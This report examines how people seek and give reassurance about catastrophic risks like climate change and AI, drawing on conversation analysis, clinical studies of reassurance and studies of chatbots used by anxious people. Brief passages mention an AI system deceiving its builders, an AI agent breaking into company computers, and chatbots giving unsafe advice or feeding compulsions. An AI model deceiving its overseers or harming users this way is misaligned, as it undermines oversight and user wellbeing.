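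People can end talk about a problem with an optimistic projection, a remark that the problem will work out. In a consultation that Charlotte Albury analysed, a GP told a patient with slightly high blood pressure that losing "a bit of weight" would bring it down, so that it "won't even be borderline anymore". Albury points out that the GP made both the problem and the effort of solving it sound small.

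Schegloff and Sacks observe in *Opening up Closings* (1973) that the ordinary rules of conversation never bring it to an end, because whenever one speaker finishes, it is somebody else's turn. Someone who simply stops replying seems angry or brusque, so speakers have to show each other that they are ready to stop. One of them can offer a proverb or some conventional wisdom that could serve as the lesson of their discussion, and if the other agrees, they can both treat the subject as finished. In one recording, Theresa says that "things uh always work out for the best", Dorrinne replies "Oh certainly", and they are saying goodbye a few words later.

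Dorrinne could agree at once because Theresa's remark contained nothing she would want to dispute. If Theresa had said there was a 70% chance of things working out by June, Dorrinne might have asked how she knew, and the call would have gone on longer. Because such remarks are vague, they work well for ending a conversation, though they are useless as forecasts.

Gloomy remarks can close a subject too. "That's life" would have worked nearly as well for Theresa. Drew and Holt, in *Figures of speech* (1998), found that speakers regularly use figurative expressions when they sum up a topic and begin to leave it. Their examples include "had a good innings" and "come to the end of her tether", the second of which offers little comfort. The need to close a topic explains why people say something general, but not why it is so often hopeful.

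### From bad news to good

The sociologist Douglas Maynard collected announcements of good and bad news in homes and clinics. In *Bad News, Good News* (2003), he argued that people tend to announce good news directly but delay bad news or hint at it, and that after bad news is announced, they often look for something good to move on to.

Holt (1993), in *The structure of death announcements*, found that speakers' comments frequently became more positive even when they had begun by treating a death as bad news, ending in what she calls a "bright side sequence". They would say, for example, that the person had died peacefully or had been able to work until the end, and then change the subject.

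In *Managing Optimism* (2003), the communication researcher Wayne Beach examined one family's telephone calls about the mother's cancer. The full set of 54 calls runs from her diagnosis to her death thirteen months later. In the first call, the father told his son that she was in a lot of pain and that her painkillers were hardly helping. The son quietly said "wow". The father went on, "But she did have two nice things happen today", and described an old friend's visit to the hospital.

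The good news was true but had no bearing on whether she would live. It moved them on from a subject neither had anything more to say about. They talked for at least another fifteen minutes, so the father was not trying to get off the phone. Beach contrasts this call with Holt's ten cases, in which most listeners had not been close to the person who had died, and turning to the bright side often ended the subject and sometimes the call. Party guests who ask about climate change are presumably more like Holt's listeners than like the son.

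In the second call, the son, who had just heard about his mother's disease, asked her where their magic wand was. She began to laugh, stopped, and said she had no idea. After a pause, she began comforting him, although she was the one who was ill. She told him that all a person can do is find a reason to keep fighting and keep being hopeful. Beach thinks she was partly protecting him. Later she told him a funny story about a sign he had put up in her room, which had baffled a member of staff.

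Experts on catastrophic risk can end up doing something similar. After bringing up a frightening subject, they may feel responsible for the other person's mood when the conversation ends. The comparison is imperfect, because the mother loved her son, and an expert may never see a fellow party guest again. But the host would still not want the expert to leave that guest upset.

Hospice clinicians can follow bad news with a promise to keep the patient comfortable, which offers families more than a cheerful remark. Anderson, Stone and colleagues (2021) recorded clinicians talking to the families of people who were about to die. *Transitioning out of prognostic talk in discussions with families of hospice patients* traces how 20 of these conversations moved on from how long the patient had left. In eleven, a relative acknowledged the prognosis, the clinician promised to keep the patient comfortable,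 and the relative approved. In eight, the relatives first raised other questions or worries, and the clinician dealt with those before turning to comfort. In the remaining conversation, the doctor moved to end the discussion straight after the prognosis.

In the transcripts, the clinicians' language became firmer when they moved from prognosis to care. One doctor said "think" and "probably" about the time left, but "definitely" about preventing pain. Another spoke of "the body" when explaining how it was failing, but used the patient's name when explaining how the staff would look after him. The comfort was honest because it concerned something the staff could largely control. A climate scientist at a party can promise a stranger little of that kind. To end on a hopeful note, she has to say something optimistic about the danger itself or find an equivalent of the old friend's visit.

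Politeness also pushes the expert toward reassurance. Vehkakoski (2020), in *"Can do!" Teacher Promotion of Optimism in Response to Student Failure Expectation*, filmed 25 special-education lessons in Finland and found 52 sequences in which a teacher responded to a pupil's prediction of failure with encouragement. She explains that people usually prefer to agree with a speaker's judgement, but when someone runs themselves down, the supportive reply is to disagree. An expert faces the same situation when a guest says "so we're all doomed, then", because "yes" would sound unkind whatever the evidence. The guest may not mean it as a forecast. Vehkakoski notes that pupils who say they can't do something are sometimes complaining about the task or trying to get out of it, and "we're doomed" is often a complaint about politicians.

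### Arguments that everyone recognises

Myers's study is the closest to this report's subject because its participants discussed public dangers rather than a private misfortune. He used thirty focus groups from six research projects at Lancaster University, on topics such as nuclear waste, genetically modified food and animal experiments. Most participants were strangers to one another. He selected the passages about public choices that involved uncertain dangers to life or health.

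When a question was awkward to answer, speakers tended to reply with a commonplace, a familiar general argument that fits many occasions. In one group, the moderator asked small-business owners whether the media had influenced them over BSE. Saying yes would make them look suggestible, but saying no might make them look uninformed. Andrew replied that you had more chance of winning the lottery a dozen times than of getting BSE. Jeff added that with smoking, you have the choice. Nobody asked where the lottery figure came from or whether smoking was a fair comparison.

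Myers sorts the commonplaces into five families. Each commonplace has at least one other that contradicts it or weighs against it, and speakers often answer one commonplace with another. The remarks below are paraphrases from his transcripts.

| Family | What is at issue | Someone says | Someone else might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether it could happen | It's still a risk | There's a risk with everything |
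| Scale | How large the risk is | You're likelier to win the lottery | It depends how big the risk is |
| Proximity | How close the danger is | A nuclear accident matters more than sewage on the beach | A mother worries about what affects her children |
| Time | What may come to light later | By the time they realise, it will be too late | If they don't do this, they'll do something else |
| Self and others | Who bears the risk and who is responsible | All the deaths would fall on one community | People who work there know the risks |

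Commonplaces let people disagree without a confrontation. Sean, who had grown up on a farm, claimed that the rubella jab killed more babies every year than BSE ever would. Myers calls figures like this fanciful. Sally disagreed, but instead of disputing the figure, she said that many more babies would be born with disabilities without the jab. Myers argues that in ordinary conversation she could challenge Sean's comparison without making him lose face, but not his numbers.

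Similarly, when a moderator read out the nuclear industry's view that the risk from its waste was "absolutely minute", Danielle said that it was still a risk. Gerry replied, "there's a risk with everything isn't there". Danielle said "yeah", although his remark played down the danger she had just stressed. Neither of them learned anything about nuclear waste from the exchange, though both remarks were true.

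Commonplaces do not always comfort people. A group of women in Lancashire were discussing genetically modified tomatoes and whether some harm might appear in twenty years' time. One of them asked who would have thought of mad cow disease ten years ago, when everyone ate the beef. The others agreed. The comparison made the danger seem larger, although nobody had checked whether the tomatoes resembled the beef.

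Myers's evidence shows that people can keep talk about danger going with general remarks that nobody examines, whether those remarks are comforting or worrying. It does not show that such talk tends to move towards comfort. Comforting remarks such as "there's a risk with everything" probably do better towards the end of a topic, because they give people a reason to move on, while "who would have thought?" encourages them to keep worrying. Myers did not test this, and he deliberately counted nothing. His groups also had a moderator with a list of topics, so the participants seldom had to change the subject themselves.

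### Which feelings people may voice

Local customs affect which remarks feel safe. The American sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–01 in a Norwegian town that depended partly on skiing. Snow came very late that year. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she reports that the townspeople knew about climate change and remarked on the strange weather, but rarely discussed it further. The subject made them feel afraid, guilty and helpless, and they expected one another to be tough, optimistic and in control. People could say "the winters aren't what they were" as small talk, but adding that this frightened them would have gone against those expectations, even though many of their listeners felt the same.

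People can also misread how others feel. In *Climate of silence* (2016), the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found that American students who cared about climate change but wrongly thought their fellow students did not were less willing to discuss it than those who knew that others cared too. They mainly expected to look less competent and, to a smaller extent, to be disliked.

Comforting remarks could help keep people mistaken about how worried others are. If ten worried people at a dinner each say that somebody will probably sort the climate out, none of them is lying about the climate, but each is hiding their own worry. Each person hears nine others who sound unworried and concludes that it would be odd to say anything else next time.

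People who do speak up often say they are ignored or dismissed. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Among those who talked to others about climate change, 48% said that people had ignored or dismissed them. We can't tell from this figure what the other people said. Some may have scoffed, and some may have said "you'll be fine", meaning to be kind. Listeners can use the same words to end an awkward conversation or to cheer someone up, and a worried young person could easily take either as a dismissal.

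### An invented conversation

The following conversation is invented. Tom meets Priya, who works on AI risk, at a friend's birthday party.

1. Tom asks what she does. He is being polite, and has no particular interest in the answer.
2. "I try to stop AI from going badly wrong," says Priya. This is a mild version, and it lets him drop the subject if he wants to.
3. "Badly wrong how?" he asks. By asking for more, he has taken some responsibility for what comes next.
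4. "Some of us think it could kill everyone," she says. This is the bad news, and it threatens Tom's face, because he must now either seem complacent or seem to doubt her.
5. "Wow," says Tom. "Mind you, people said that about nuclear weapons." He has found a commonplace about the past, which neither accepts her claim nor rejects it.
6. "They did, and there were some close calls," she replies, with a commonplace of her own. Neither of them asks whether AI is much like a nuclear weapon.
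7. "We'll muddle through, though, won't we?" says Tom. Here is the request for comfort. It is also an optimistic projection, which she only has to agree with for the subject to close.
8. "Well, there are a lot of clever people working on it," says Priya. "Have you had any cake?" She has gone along with his tone, and she offers a new subject before he can ask what the clever people have achieved.

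A minute earlier, Tom did not know there was anything to be reassured about. If Priya goes home and complains that everybody wants her to say it will be fine, she will report his words correctly but perhaps misjudge what he wanted. Her reply was true, but he could take it to mean that the problem is under control. She could have replied differently, but few other replies would have let them move on to the cake as quickly.

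Tom may also have been frightened, and he would have said the same thing either way. His later behavior is a better clue. If he finds Priya later that night and asks how long she thinks we have, he wanted more than to change the subject.

### Arguments, jokes and silence

Many conversations about danger end differently. Some turn into arguments, even though people tend to protect each other's face, because a person sometimes loses more face by letting a remark pass than by arguing over it. If Tom had just told the whole table that fears about AI were hype, "we'll muddle through" would have looked like a retreat, and he might have asked Priya for her evidence instead. An argument can also start if Priya keeps the subject open by saying "no, I don't think we will". Tom then has to defend as a forecast something he may have said only to be agreeable, and he might defend it quite hard because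 people are watching.

Jokes about bad news can be misunderstood. In *On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles*, Jefferson (1984) examined when it is appropriate for a listener to laugh. People who describe a trouble often laugh a little to show that they are bearing up, while the listener normally stays serious. Everyone knows whose trouble a cancer diagnosis is, but when an expert tells a guest about a danger to the whole world, the trouble is also the guest's, and he has as much right as she does to laugh bravely. If he says "at least I won't have to pay off the mortgage," he may be frightened and joking about his own death, but the expert may think he is joking about her work.

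Speakers often hold back when a listener steers away from the subject. In one of the calls in Jefferson's 1985 paper, a woman tells her sister that she and a friend swam in the nude until two in the morning. The sister laughs, mentions the moonlight and the stars, and then says how terribly the wind blew. The first woman starts talking about the weather too. Almost forty minutes later the swim comes up again, and the sister says that she has always liked swimming in the nude. The first woman then tells her a more embarrassing detail that she had been holding back.

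Jefferson concludes that what a listener does affects whether a speaker tells the rest. An expert who mentions her work and gets a remark about the weather in reply may likewise never reach the part that frightens her. The listener could then go home thinking the expert isn't very worried, and tell others so.

A theory that can explain comfort, argument, jokes and silence may fit any outcome, so we should test it with predictions that could fail. If people ask for comfort partly because they need to close a subject, they should ask mostly near the end of it, and a guest who gets a vague, friendly answer should usually move on. These requests should also be rarer in private emails to experts than in conversation, because someone writing an email has no silence to fill and can stop at any time. If many strangers email climate scientists to ask whether everything will be all right, then many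 people want the answer for its own sake.

The hopeful "last question" that climate panellists complain about fits the first prediction, but a panel chair plans that question in advance. Nobody appears to have published recordings of friends or party guests discussing existential risk, so researchers have been unable to test the rest. Neat endings may also be easier to find than typical ones. Yang (2019), in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, notes that analysts can identify an abrupt change of subject more easily than a gradual one, although Sacks thought gradual changes were more common. For example, people can drift from sea levels to the seaside to somebody's holiday, and so stop discussing the danger without anyone having to say that things will be fine.

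The recordings that do exist also differ from talk about existential risk in who is in danger. The mother had cancer, and her son could sympathise as someone who did not. Priya has told Tom about a danger to both of them, so it isn't obvious who should comfort whom. He can get around this by treating it as her trouble and saying that it must be hard to think about such things all day. He would mean it kindly, but she might be annoyed, because she was talking about a danger to him too and he has answered as though the problem were her state of mind.

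## Why relief from reassurance often fades

If Tom was frightened, Priya's cheerful answer may have helped him for an evening. Clinicians who treat anxiety see some patients whose relief never lasts much longer than that, however often they are reassured. They developed their explanation for this with people who fear illness or have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Parts of it also apply to ordinary medical patients, but less of it applies to someone who has just heard that AI could kill everyone.

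### The reassurance cycle

Suppose that a man with a headache is afraid he has a brain tumour.

1. His worry rises, and he asks his wife whether it could be serious.
2. She tells him that it is only a headache.
3. Within a minute or two he feels better.
4. Because asking brought relief, he is more likely to ask the next time he is frightened. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it takes away something unpleasant.
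5. An hour later he begins to doubt the answer. His wife is not a doctor, she didn't look up from her book, and she may only have been kind.
6. His worry returns, and he asks her again or rings the surgery.

*A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* (Christensen and Haynos, 2020) adds that asking for reassurance can strain the relationship, which makes the answers worse. For example, a wife who has heard about her husband's headache nine times might say "you're fine" so unconvincingly that he has more reason to doubt her than when he first asked.

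The psychologists Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick, who wrote about persistent fears of illness, explain the cycle partly as avoidance. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) draws on their work and compares reassurance to avoiding the object of a phobia. Someone who is afraid of dogs and crosses the road feels better at once, but never finds out that the dog would have ignored him. Similarly, the man with the headache never finds out that his fear would have passed if he had said nothing. On this view, asking does harm only when it becomes a lasting habit.

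Writers on OCD describe much the same sequence. People with OCD have unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking a relative whether the thought is true can be a compulsion. Barkhuff (2026) explains in *Reassurance Robots* that a compulsion often brings temporary relief but tends to make the symptoms worse in the long run. Clinicians call a relative's help with a compulsion "accommodation".

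The person who gives the reassurance often feels better as well. Christensen and Haynos describe a woman who is nervous about a presentation and turns to a friend. The friend calms her down and then feels calmer too, because the woman's nerves had been upsetting her. They say such exchanges are common and often good for both people. But the relief also gives both people a reason to repeat them. An expert who tells a worried guest that things will probably be fine sees him relax, but she isn't there when he starts worrying again later.

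The cycle can occur even if the reassurance has no effect. People tend to ask when their worry is at its worst, and it usually eases after a while anyway. The man with the headache might well have felt better in an hour without his wife's help, but if he gives her the credit, he still learns to ask her.

### Cancer patients in remission

Stark and colleagues looked for the cycle among 95 outpatients in Leeds who had been treated for breast or testicular cancer and showed no remaining sign of it. These patients resemble people who worry about a catastrophe more than the man with the headache does, because their cancer could return and no doctor could promise that it wouldn't.

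The patients filled in an anxiety questionnaire just before a consultation, just after it, a week later, and before their next appointment. The researchers recorded the consultations and sorted the doctors' reassuring remarks into four kinds. Doctors made at least one such remark in 97% of the 190 consultations.

| Kind of remark | Example | Share of consultations | Link with anxiety later |
|---|---|---|---|
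| Simple | "Don't worry" | 72% | None reported |
| Explanation | "That's due to…" | 60% | None reported |
| Spontaneous, before the patient raised a concern | "You look well" | 49% | Higher by the next appointment (P=0.04), but not clearly so after adjustment (P=0.12) |
| A plan | "We will do some tests" | 38% | Higher after a week, with adjustment (P=0.01) |

In one study, patients' anxiety fell right after the first consultation but returned to its original level by the second. This resembles the reassurance cycle, but the size of the initial fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance the doctor gave. Patients may simply have been glad that the appointment was over. The study cannot show what would have happened without reassurance, since almost every patient received some.

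The return of anxiety is also weaker evidence than it seems, because patients gave both their first and last answers shortly before seeing a cancer doctor, when most people would be nervous. Stark and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to earlier research in which patients who answered at home over a year also became worried again after reassurance.

The result for plans held after adjustment for other differences between patients, but it has an ordinary explanation. "We will do some tests" is not very comforting, and people waiting for tests have something new to worry about. The doctors may also have ordered tests for the symptoms that worried them most.

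Among the patients who had been most anxious at the start, those who heard few spontaneous reassuring remarks from their doctors became calmer by the next appointment, while those who heard many became more anxious. The recordings gave little sign that doctors had said things like "you look well" more often to patients who looked frightened. Stark and colleagues suggest that attempts to comfort a patient may fail when the doctor does not yet know what the patient fears. But nobody assigned patients to hear more or fewer remarks, so the remarks may not have caused the difference.

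About a third of the patients scored as high on a measure of health anxiety as people attending a psychology clinic. These patients mentioned an average of 2.3 symptoms per consultation, against 1.3 for the rest. The researchers counted mentioning a symptom as asking for reassurance, which is debatable in a cancer clinic, where doctors want to hear about new symptoms. The difficulty of classifying these mentions shows how hard it can be to tell excessive asking from sensible vigilance when the danger is real.

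### Normal test results

A normal test result should reassure patients more than kind words do. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomised trials covering 3,828 patients. The patients had symptoms such as indigestion, back pain or palpitations, but their doctors thought serious illness was unlikely. In each trial, one group had a test straight away, such as an X-ray or an endoscopy, and the other did not.

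Over the following months the tests made little difference. In the three trials that measured worry over illness, the odds of being worried were 13% lower for patients who had been tested, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 39% higher. Two trials found no effect on general anxiety. In ten trials, patients who had been tested were as likely to still have their symptoms as those who had not.

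Rolfe and Burton think the tests probably reassured people briefly. They cite observational studies in which patients' worries returned within hours of a normal result, whereas the trials first measured worry weeks later. Patients seem to value the short relief anyway. In a trial of spinal X-rays, they were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal result, although the X-ray had no discernible effect on how worried they were.

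These patients are a useful comparison for party guests because doctors had not picked them out as unusually anxious. If comfort fades for people with ordinary indigestion, it may also fade for ordinary people worried about the climate.

But the trials don't support the rest of the cycle. If relief taught these patients to ask again, those who had been tested should have gone back to the doctor more often. After excluding two trials that differed sharply from the others, Rolfe and Burton found that tested patients went back slightly less often. The effect was small, since doctors would have to test 16 to 26 people to prevent one visit. Some patients may have looked for reassurance online instead, which a count of visits would miss.

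In one trial that offered brain scans to people with chronic daily headaches, the scan reduced worry about illness more in highly anxious patients than in calmer ones. This goes against the idea that reassurance works worst for the most anxious. Rolfe and Burton had no comparable figures from the other trials, so the result could be a fluke, but it is still a reason not to tell a very frightened person that facts won't help.

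### Explanation and warmth

Some psychologists divide reassurance into a quick feeling of relief and a slower change in what a person believes about their symptoms. A patient who learns that her chest pain comes from a strained muscle can recognise the pain when it returns. If her doctor only smiled and told her not to worry, she has no explanation to rely on when it does.

Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed studies that followed patients after they saw a doctor. They compared explanation (cognitive reassurance) with warmth and empathy (affective reassurance). They found that explanation was associated with fewer concerns and greater satisfaction immediately after the consultation in eight studies, improved symptoms later in seven, and less use of health care in three. Warmth was associated only with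 patients' satisfaction.

In three of the better studies, patients who had noticed more warmth and optimism from their doctor even had worse symptoms later. This doesn't show that warmth made them worse, because doctors may be kinder to patients who seem to be struggling. Doctors may also find it easier to explain complaints that will clear up on their own. Both tendencies would make explanation look more effective than it is.

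Trials are better evidence because researchers decide who gets the explanation. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes a review of treatment for low back pain by Adrian Traeger and colleagues. Patients were more reassured by practitioners trained to teach them about back pain in a structured way than by usual care. Teaching 17 patients prevented one further visit, which is about as effective as testing them and presumably much cheaper. Rolfe and Burton also mention three trials in which a brief intervention, such as an information sheet about chest pain, made patients more reassured by a normal test result.

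The Leeds study is a reason to be cautious about this. The oncologists explained symptoms in 60% of the consultations, but their explanations were not associated with lower anxiety afterwards. An explanation as short as "That's due to the radiotherapy" may not be enough to change what someone believes. Or explanations may help less when people know that their next pain could have a different cause.

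Warmth may still help without any claim about the danger. The psychologists Rachael Neal and Adam Radomsky tested this in *How Do I Say This?*, an experiment on how partners respond to requests for reassurance. According to a summary collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, 51 people received the kind of reply clinicians usually recommend, which aims to stop the partner from giving in to the requests. Another 51 received replies focused on support.

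People found the supportive replies much more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had received support would give the higher rating about four times in five. People who had received support also sought less reassurance afterwards, but only by 0.33 standard deviations, so in a random pair the supported person would seek less about six times in ten. With groups of this size, a simple comparison would show a difference as large as 0.33 by chance roughly one time in ten.

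The experiment suggests that someone can withhold reassurance kindly without encouraging more requests. It does not show that support calms people better than "you'll be fine" does, because neither group received plain reassurance.

### Asking a chatbot

A husband who keeps asking his wife for reassurance about a headache eventually irritates her, which puts some limit on how often he asks. But a chatbot will usually answer the same question forty times, at any hour and in the same friendly tone.

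In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff studied 100 posts about AI from an online forum for people with OCD. About a third described using AI to relieve an obsession, often by asking for reassurance, and many of these posters knew this was a compulsion and wanted help to stop. One person had begun taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of their friends. They wrote, in a post that Barkhuff reworded to protect their privacy, "I think my friends think I'm better since I stopped annoying them".

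Some people also feared AI itself. Of the 35 posts about obsessions involving AI, 16 were existential in Barkhuff's sense, which includes the fear of losing one's work to a machine. One person had been reading the news and worried that AI would "destroy the world". The posts about seeking comfort from chatbots mostly concerned private matters, such as a possible pregnancy. But someone could easily ask a chatbot every night whether AI will kill everyone, and a cheerful answer might be even easier to doubt than one from a spouse because it comes from the technology they fear.

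The posts can't show how common any of this is, since people who are content with their chatbot have less reason to write to an OCD forum about it. Some posters were pleased, and one said AI always helped them out of a spiral. Chatbots also behaved inconsistently. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, and another said a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

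People outside such forums also like how easy chatbots are to reach. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is based on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to one during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. A third of the 53 said they had feared other people's judgment, and others had not wanted to be a burden. One wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". About four in five were satisfied with the conversation they described.

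The satisfaction that people reported to Ajmani and colleagues does not show whether the help lasted. Patients in Leeds were also calmer when they left the clinic, which did not show whether their relief would last. Ajmani and colleagues asked each person about one memorable occasion and recruited only people who had already turned to AI for help. Many of them were also in much worse trouble than someone worried about the news, and help from a chatbot that lasted only through the night may have been enough for them.

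Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026), in *Can I Trust My Body?*, followed one person for much longer. The first author, who has panic disorder, examined three years of his own ChatGPT conversations and matched them with his medical records and the recollections of friends, family and clinicians. Together, these sources cover 43 panic or panic-like episodes, and he used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

In one episode, he told ChatGPT that his blood pressure was 150/90 and he was afraid he might suddenly die. It replied that this reading alone was not an emergency. He measured again, got nearly 160, and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. Half an hour later he reported that his blood pressure was "finally" down to 125/79. ChatGPT told him to stop measuring. He admitted he had already measured it more than thirty times, and his records do not show whether he stopped.

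On another occasion, ChatGPT told him he could stop worrying about a new medicine's effect on his blood pressure if his readings stayed within certain limits for two or three days and he had no warning symptoms. In his next message, he asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT reassured him that it was and gave him more criteria to monitor.

An explanation seems to have done him more good. During an early attack his hands and feet went numb, and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He gradually learned to recognise the feeling, and does not remember it troubling him after the autumn of 2025. However, the same conversation included unsafe advice about breathing into a paper bag. His new understanding had limits too. When he woke up one morning with unusually low blood pressure, it did not match what he knew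 about panic, and he called an ambulance.

Pan and colleagues propose that chatbot designers aim for "closure", which means helping a person to stop checking or asking. A chatbot should explain what a measurement is for and when to stop taking it, following a clinician's plan if there is one, and should not routinely end its answers by asking for another symptom. They want researchers to examine whether people stop, and whether stopping delays care that they need. The proposal is sensible, but it is based on the experience of one man who also had medication, a counsellor and good friends, and nobody has yet tested it on others.

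*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests chatbots with scripts for invented users, including one with OCD who keeps asking for promises that something they fear won't happen. A chatbot does well if it gently limits the reassurance and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on scripted conversations with 49 AI models. AI models wrote the scenarios, on subjects such as loneliness and grief, and another model played the users, so the results cannot show how long a real person's relief would last.

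The researchers can measure how the models respond. The leading models scored lowest on withholding advice when appropriate. A single instruction to listen rather than solve the problem raised the score of one, GPT-5, by about three and a half points out of ten. When the researchers told a model to refuse every time and refer the user to a professional, it scored badly on the same measure because the AI judge rated this response as dismissive. Designers can apparently improve how a chatbot responds to a worried person with little effort, but not by making it refuse outright.

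### When nobody can rule the danger out

The clinical account assumes that the first answer was good enough. The man with the headache almost certainly has no tumour, so his doubts do him no good. A doctor can sometimes show this very clearly with a scan. In an invented example, 2% of people with his symptoms have a tumour and a scan finds 95% of tumours. After a clear scan, his chance of having one is about one in a thousand, and it makes sense to help him live with the remaining uncertainty.

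Priya has no equivalent of a medical scan to show Tom. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, her estimate will still be 10% however patiently she talks with him. When Tom realizes the next morning that she didn't really say it would be fine, his relief fades because he has thought about her answer. A therapist would be wrong to treat this as a symptom.

Worry about a real danger can also return because something has happened. A person who felt better on Monday may read on Thursday that an AI agent has broken into a company's computers. It therefore helps to know whether anything has changed since the person last asked. Projections of sea level change little from month to month, so someone who asks about them every week is probably looking for comfort. AI changes faster, and someone who asks a researcher again after six months may want an up-to-date answer.

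Most people who ask for reassurance at parties are not ill. Barkhuff reports that 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, so a party of forty might include one of them. Some other guests will have health anxiety or simply worry a great deal. A kind word will probably help the rest, as it helped the woman with the presentation. But her presentation would be over by Friday, while someone afraid of what AI or the climate will do over the next thirty years has to live with that fear for much longer.

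Some ways of worrying about a real danger are not useful. The patients in Leeds had good reason to watch for a relapse, but some were more anxious than was helpful to them. Someone may be right about climate change and still gain nothing by reading about it at three in the morning. Whether worry leads people to act on a danger is a separate question.

Comfort without explanation may not last. This fairly modest claim doesn't depend on the patient being ill or the fear being false. The trials of medical tests and the studies of explanation both suggest this, though nobody in them was asking about a catastrophe. To test the claim directly, researchers could give worried guests either a cheerful remark or a short explanation, then telephone them a week later to see whether the relief had lasted. If Tom only wanted to close the subject, it wouldn't matter to him whether the comfort lasted beyond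 the conversation.

An explanation can still help a worried person when the next headline appears, whereas "We'll muddle through" gives them nothing to counter it with. Someone who believes that civilisation will collapse as soon as warming passes 1.5°C can learn that the damage grows with each fraction of a degree, and that scientists do not expect it to jump suddenly at that number. They may still worry, but the news that the world has passed 1.5°C will frighten them less.

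But explanation calms medical patients largely because most of them aren't seriously ill. In the trials Rolfe and Burton reviewed, at most about 3% of patients had a serious disease such as cancer. If a danger is grave, a good explanation may convince a person of it just as lastingly. Someone who comes to understand why an AI system might deceive the people who built it could remember that for years, and be more frightened than before she asked.

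## The dilemma for experts who are asked for comfort

Suppose Tom does find Priya later in the evening and asks whether he and his children will be all right. Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next fifty years. She can comfort him, warn him, tell him how uncertain she is, or decline to answer.

"You'll be fine" is the kindest reply in the moment, but an expert can't honestly promise it. If the person who asked later reads something the expert has published that contradicts it, they may wonder what else the expert says to be nice.

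An expert's warning is honest if it gives the odds along with the danger, but it can also be cruel and make the expert look unhinged. Richard Smith, a professor who co-wrote a book on AI and human extinction, gives two examples from his own life in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (2026). At his brother's sixtieth birthday party, he "ranted at some unknown couple about the end of days", and they fled to the buffet and then went home. At a university talk, he grabbed the microphone and announced that people were engaged in the worst thing humans had ever done. By his own account, he terrified the undergraduates and his colleagues thought he was a loon.

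"Nobody knows" is the safest answer for Priya's reputation, because nothing that happens can prove her wrong. It is also true, but she has an estimate and would be keeping it from someone who had asked. Uncertainty is also harder for some people to bear than a bad forecast, because they can't plan around it.

An expert who declines to answer avoids lying and keeps her feelings to herself. Marvel dodged the question about hope on the radio and seems to have lost nothing, since the interviewer had another question ready. But Tom has only one question, and he may take a refusal to answer it as bad news, just as most patients assume the worst when a doctor looks at a scan and says she would rather not comment.

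### A lie about coral reefs

Barbara Moran, a climate correspondent at a Boston radio station, was telling her 13-year-old son that most of the world's coral reefs will almost certainly die. When his eyes filled with tears, she stopped and said the reefs would be OK. In WBUR's *Many scientists don’t want to tell the truth about climate change* (2023), she admits that she knew this was untrue and that it was wrong to lie.

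She thinks climate scientists do the same to the public. In March 2023 the UN's climate panel reported that warming would soon pass 1.5°C. She writes that most scientists still kept saying that the world must act now to stay below that limit, or that doing so was still technically possible. She called Kristina Dahl of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, who told her that the goal was "largely unrealistic" but that she wasn't ready to give it up. Dahl compared it to driving her son to school when they have left too late. She still takes the fastest route, because one minute late is better for him than an hour late.

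Moran accepts that every tenth of a degree matters. But she thinks the goal has become "magical thinking", and that scientists who shield people from despair are treating them like children.

Dahl's comparison defends the goal well. A driver can try to arrive on time and still warn the school that she will be late, which is roughly what Dahl did when Moran rang. Scientists mislead people only if they repeat the goal to an audience that will mistake it for a forecast. Moran's evidence that they do this on purpose is a handful of remarks, and one of them, about the risk of "demotivation", came from Pascal Lamy, who is a former head of the World Trade Organization rather than a scientist.

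Her lie was easier to undo than a public one, because she could correct it at breakfast the next day, whereas a scientist who misleads a radio audience can't reach all of those listeners again. But she also objects to the lie because it could affect her son's choices. If he believes the reefs are safe, he has no reason to become a biologist who tries to save them. Few thirteen-year-olds will become marine biologists, but false comfort can also affect smaller decisions, such as what to study or how to vote, and the person who gives it makes some of those decisions for the other person.

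The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, distinguishes lying from not raising a subject. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he writes that he would not lie to his grandmother if she asked him on her deathbed whether there was a heaven, but that it would be cruel to bring it up unasked. He wouldn't hide the danger of AI from his children either, though he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

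Under this rule, Moran had no duty to mention the reefs. Once she had mentioned them, she could have stopped there or said that some might survive. Priya has less freedom under the rule because Tom has asked.

### Why experts understate danger

Experts often comfort people without meaning to, by choosing the least alarming claim they can defend. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies that compared the UN climate panel's projections with what later happened. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had suggested. The panel sometimes erred the other way, as when its first report projected more warming than occurred.

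Brysse and colleagues think the cause is partly how scientists expect one another to behave. A good scientist is supposed to be restrained and unemotional, so researchers demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a dull one. Fear of attack also makes them more cautious about frightening conclusions.

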